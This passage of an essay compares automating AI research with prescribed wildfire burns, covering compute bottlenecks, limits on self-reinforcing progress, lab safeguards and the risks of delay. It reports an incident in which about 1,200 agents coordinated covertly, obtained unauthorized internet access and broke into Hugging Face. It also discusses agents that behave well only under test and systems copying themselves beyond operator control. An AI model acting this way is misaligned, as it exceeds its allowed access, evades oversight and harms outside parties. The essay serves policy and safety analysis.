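Computing power was also growing rapidly while researchers made the software gains behind these estimates. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of what companies spend on AI research, and labor the other third. If AI multiplies the labor while compute stays fixed, *r* falls to a third of its estimated value under a standard formula for combining the two. That brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. For language models, *r* would be about 0.63, and each doubling would take 50 percent longer than the last. AI research would slow down a little more sharply than a fire in steady conditions.

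How much limited compute slows AI research depends on what kind of experiments researchers need. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found in their main model that labor could largely replace compute. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, extra labor was of little use without extra compute. They had limited data for both results.

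There is some evidence that the gains from new AI designs depend on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one. To reach the same performance, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Some of the progress that researchers have credited to new ideas may therefore have come from training bigger models. The newsletter leans toward the view that limited compute would strongly slow self-reinforcing AI progress, but it does not rule out an explosion, partly because improvements in training data may depend less on scale.

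Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

Limited compute could also slow progress too late to help. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which compute does limit progress, and finds that unlimited AI researchers would still make software improve about 30 times faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, averaged over a year, overall AI progress could easily be more than three times faster and possibly more than ten. According to that paper, a 30-fold speed-up would require a major change in how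 AI works. Any of these speed-ups would overwhelm reviewers who can check 200 changes a day.

The length of each round of research may be a more dependable limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord proves that, however much each round achieves, capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the rounds keep shrinking toward zero length. He thinks rounds would more likely reach some minimum length, after which growth would be very fast but no longer accelerating. Training runs can now take three months or more. According to Eth and Davidson, if the first run took two months and each later run were a tenth shorter than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. A company or a government could prevent this by setting a minimum time between generations.

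METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of its researchers, reviews the possible bottlenecks and finds overwhelming evidence for none of them. The researchers could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems a fair reading, so a laboratory should not count on a shortage of compute to contain the loop, even though Anthropic's Jared Kaplan ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

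### What stops the process

A wildfire eventually stops even if every crew fails, because it runs out of fuel or the weather changes. Heavy monsoon rain helped put out the 2022 New Mexico fire.

AI research has limits too, since a fixed set of computers can do only so much, so *r* must eventually fall. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace, though AI systems can generate some of their own training data in fields like math and coding.

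Nobody knows how close AI software is to its limits. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while training the largest models in early 2025 took almost 100 times as many. If AI systems could learn as efficiently as people, their software could still improve a lot.

Rules for prescribed burns can rely on seasonal rain to end a fire, and a burn boss can look up when that rain usually comes. The rules are too weak for AI research in this respect, because no similar seasonal event would stop a self-reinforcing AI process. The laboratory would have to set its own end point, for example by giving the agents a fixed budget of compute that only the authorizer can renew.

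### Agents that respond to safeguards

Unlike a fire, AI agents can do something like noticing a patrol and looking for the place where the crew is thinnest. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face for private information.

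People can misjudge a fire even though it has no intent to deceive them. At Calf Canyon, snow hid the heat about as well as deliberate concealment would have. Some safeguards also work the same way whatever the cause of the danger. For example, an agent with no network connection can't use the network, either by mistake or on purpose.

The comparison with fire fails for testing. A thermal camera works as well on the tenth visit as on the first, and a fire doesn't burn differently because someone is measuring it. But an AI agent that recognizes tests may behave well in ten tests in a row, even if it would behave badly elsewhere. Ord raises the possibility, which has no equivalent in fire, that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it.

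Laboratories have some advantages over burn crews. They can put copies of the same agent through thousands of simulated situations and examine its internal workings, while a crew can't rerun a burn on the same hillside. But the rules for test fires and patrols are too weak for AI unless the laboratory adds checks that the agents can't detect or alter.

### Thousands of burns and very few handovers

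The Forest Service lights about 4,500 burns a year, so it can estimate how often they escape. A laboratory may hand over only ten stages of its research to AI. If all ten went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since at that rate ten successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. The last stages are also the least like the earlier ones, so earlier successes are weaker evidence that they will go well.

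The theory is also less tested than it is for fire. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the usual growth model for economies where research and productivity grow a few percent a year. Researchers now apply it to a workforce that might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress almost at once, even though some experiments can't start until others finish.

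Experience with fire did not prevent the Las Dispensas burn from escaping. Its planner used standard fire models but described the fuel wrongly. AI researchers could gather better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much a lack of compute slows their progress. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the self-reinforcing process would take off, more than all the other inputs combined.

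Until someone does this work, a laboratory can copy the form of a burn prescription but not the evidence behind its numbers. It should treat a limit such as 200 changes a day as a guess and leave a wider margin than a burn planner would.

### Calling for outside help

When a burn escapes, its crew can call on engines, hotshot crews and aircraft from across the country. A laboratory that loses control of its AI agents has no similar national reserve of people to take over, and the people who understand the agents best already work there. A rival company's staff might have the skills, but they could be dealing with the same problem.

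But stopping software may not take many people. The most useful outsider could be a data center operator who can shut down the right machines. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work with operators and AI companies in advance to agree on incident procedures and develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads.

Outside help would be slower if the harm spread beyond computers. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. The burn rules on contingency resources are sound, but they depend on trained crews already existing somewhere, and for AI someone would have to create those crews first.

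### Several laboratories and no single ignition

An agency administrator decides whether to light a fire on the agency's land, but no one has that authority over AI research as a whole. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that all the major American laboratories will automate large parts of their research, almost entirely out of public view and with no single recognizable event marking the change. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that AI improves itself through thousands of tools that each make some research task easier, rather than through a single system that starts the process on its own.

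This is a good objection to treating the whole field as one prescribed burn, but it is weaker against a plan for one step at one company. Somebody decides on a particular day to let agents choose the experiments, and somebody else can refuse to sign. If the change happens too gradually for there to be such a decision, the ignition rules are largely irrelevant, but the rules for patrols and expiring approvals still apply.

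The number of laboratories also limits how much any one of them can reduce the overall risk. If five laboratories each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. If the most careful laboratory halves its own risk, that chance falls only to 21 percent. The burn rules are not enough to solve this problem because they govern how one institution lights its own fires.

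### Stopping and going back

Fire is harder to control than AI research in one respect, because it can't be paused or reversed. A burn boss who wants to pause work still has to keep a crew on the line. A laboratory can stop its agents, leave them off for a month and resume from the same point. It can also keep earlier versions and restore one if a later version goes wrong, whereas the houses that burned in Los Alamos could not be restored that way.

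Mistakes that stay inside the laboratory are less serious than the lessons from fire suggest. A laboratory can also stop between stages much more often than a burn crew can. A crew that delays after a good test fire may lose its burn window, while a laboratory that pauses after a good pilot loses mostly time and the cost of idle computers.

Restoring an earlier copy works only if the laboratory notices the problem and knows which copy predates it. It also doesn't bring back stolen data, published methods or an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' control in networks that are hard to contain. By then the laboratory would have lost its main advantage over a burn crew, the ability to return to an earlier state.

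### What builds up while AI research waits

One argument for prescribed burning is that fuel otherwise accumulates until lightning or a careless person ignites it. If delaying the automation of AI research caused a similar buildup, starting early could be safer.

Compute is the closest parallel to accumulating fuel. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI. At that rate, the stock would grow to about 11 times its size during a two-year delay. An AI research loop started after the delay could run many more automated researchers and experiments from the first day.

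A prescribed burn removes fuel, but automating AI research does not use up computers, and early success would probably attract money for more of them. Companies also decide whether to build data centers, while brush grows on its own. The buildup of compute is therefore a reason to limit compute during a delay, and only a weak reason to start sooner.

The supply of easy ideas may even shrink during a delay. Eth and Davidson argue that *r* is more likely to still be above 1 if full automation arrives sooner. If people find the easy improvements at human speed during the delay, fewer will remain for the machines to find all at once. In this respect, ordinary research resembles a prescribed burn, and waiting reduces the fuel. But larger computers may make new easy improvements possible, so the supply would shrink more if compute also grew slowly.

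Delay has other drawbacks. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, argues for going ahead. Clune takes the risks seriously but expects the benefits to outweigh them, since very capable AI might cure diseases and relieve poverty. Clune also considers self-improving AI inevitable and concludes that careful people should help build it. The same methods can also make AI safer, for example by automatically searching for a model's weaknesses and fixing them.

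The benefits of AI could be enormous, and in every year of delay, people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. This is a strong reason not to wait needlessly. But unlike a buildup of unburned fuel, these losses would not make a later start more dangerous.

Clune's argument relies on inevitability, as the case for prescribed burning relies on lightning. But lightning strikes regardless of what forest managers decide, whereas AI companies watch one another, and one company's decision to go ahead gives the others a reason to hurry. Clune also joined Chan and colleagues in urging governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, which would make little sense if nobody could influence its timing. The safety argument is better, provided automated safety work keeps up with other automated research.

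Ord argues that automated research would probably speed up the creation of dangers more than it would speed up safety research, a company's deliberations or society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from systems that are only moderately dangerous. Ord thinks these could be strong reasons against pursuing the loop, and lists speed limits and enforced pauses among the possible restrictions. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies agree not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent pace, without specific precautions. Chan and colleagues add that some legal and physical safeguards take years to establish. They also warn that a government with the power to slow research could abuse it by exempting a favored company.

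How long to wait depends on what a delay would achieve. Suppose that safe automation would be worth 50 times the benefits lost in a year of delay, and that a disaster would destroy all of that value. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points. Good research on monitoring might achieve that in a year, but the chance might rise if companies only bought more computers in that time. Nobody has measured how much waiting a year or starting early would change the risk.
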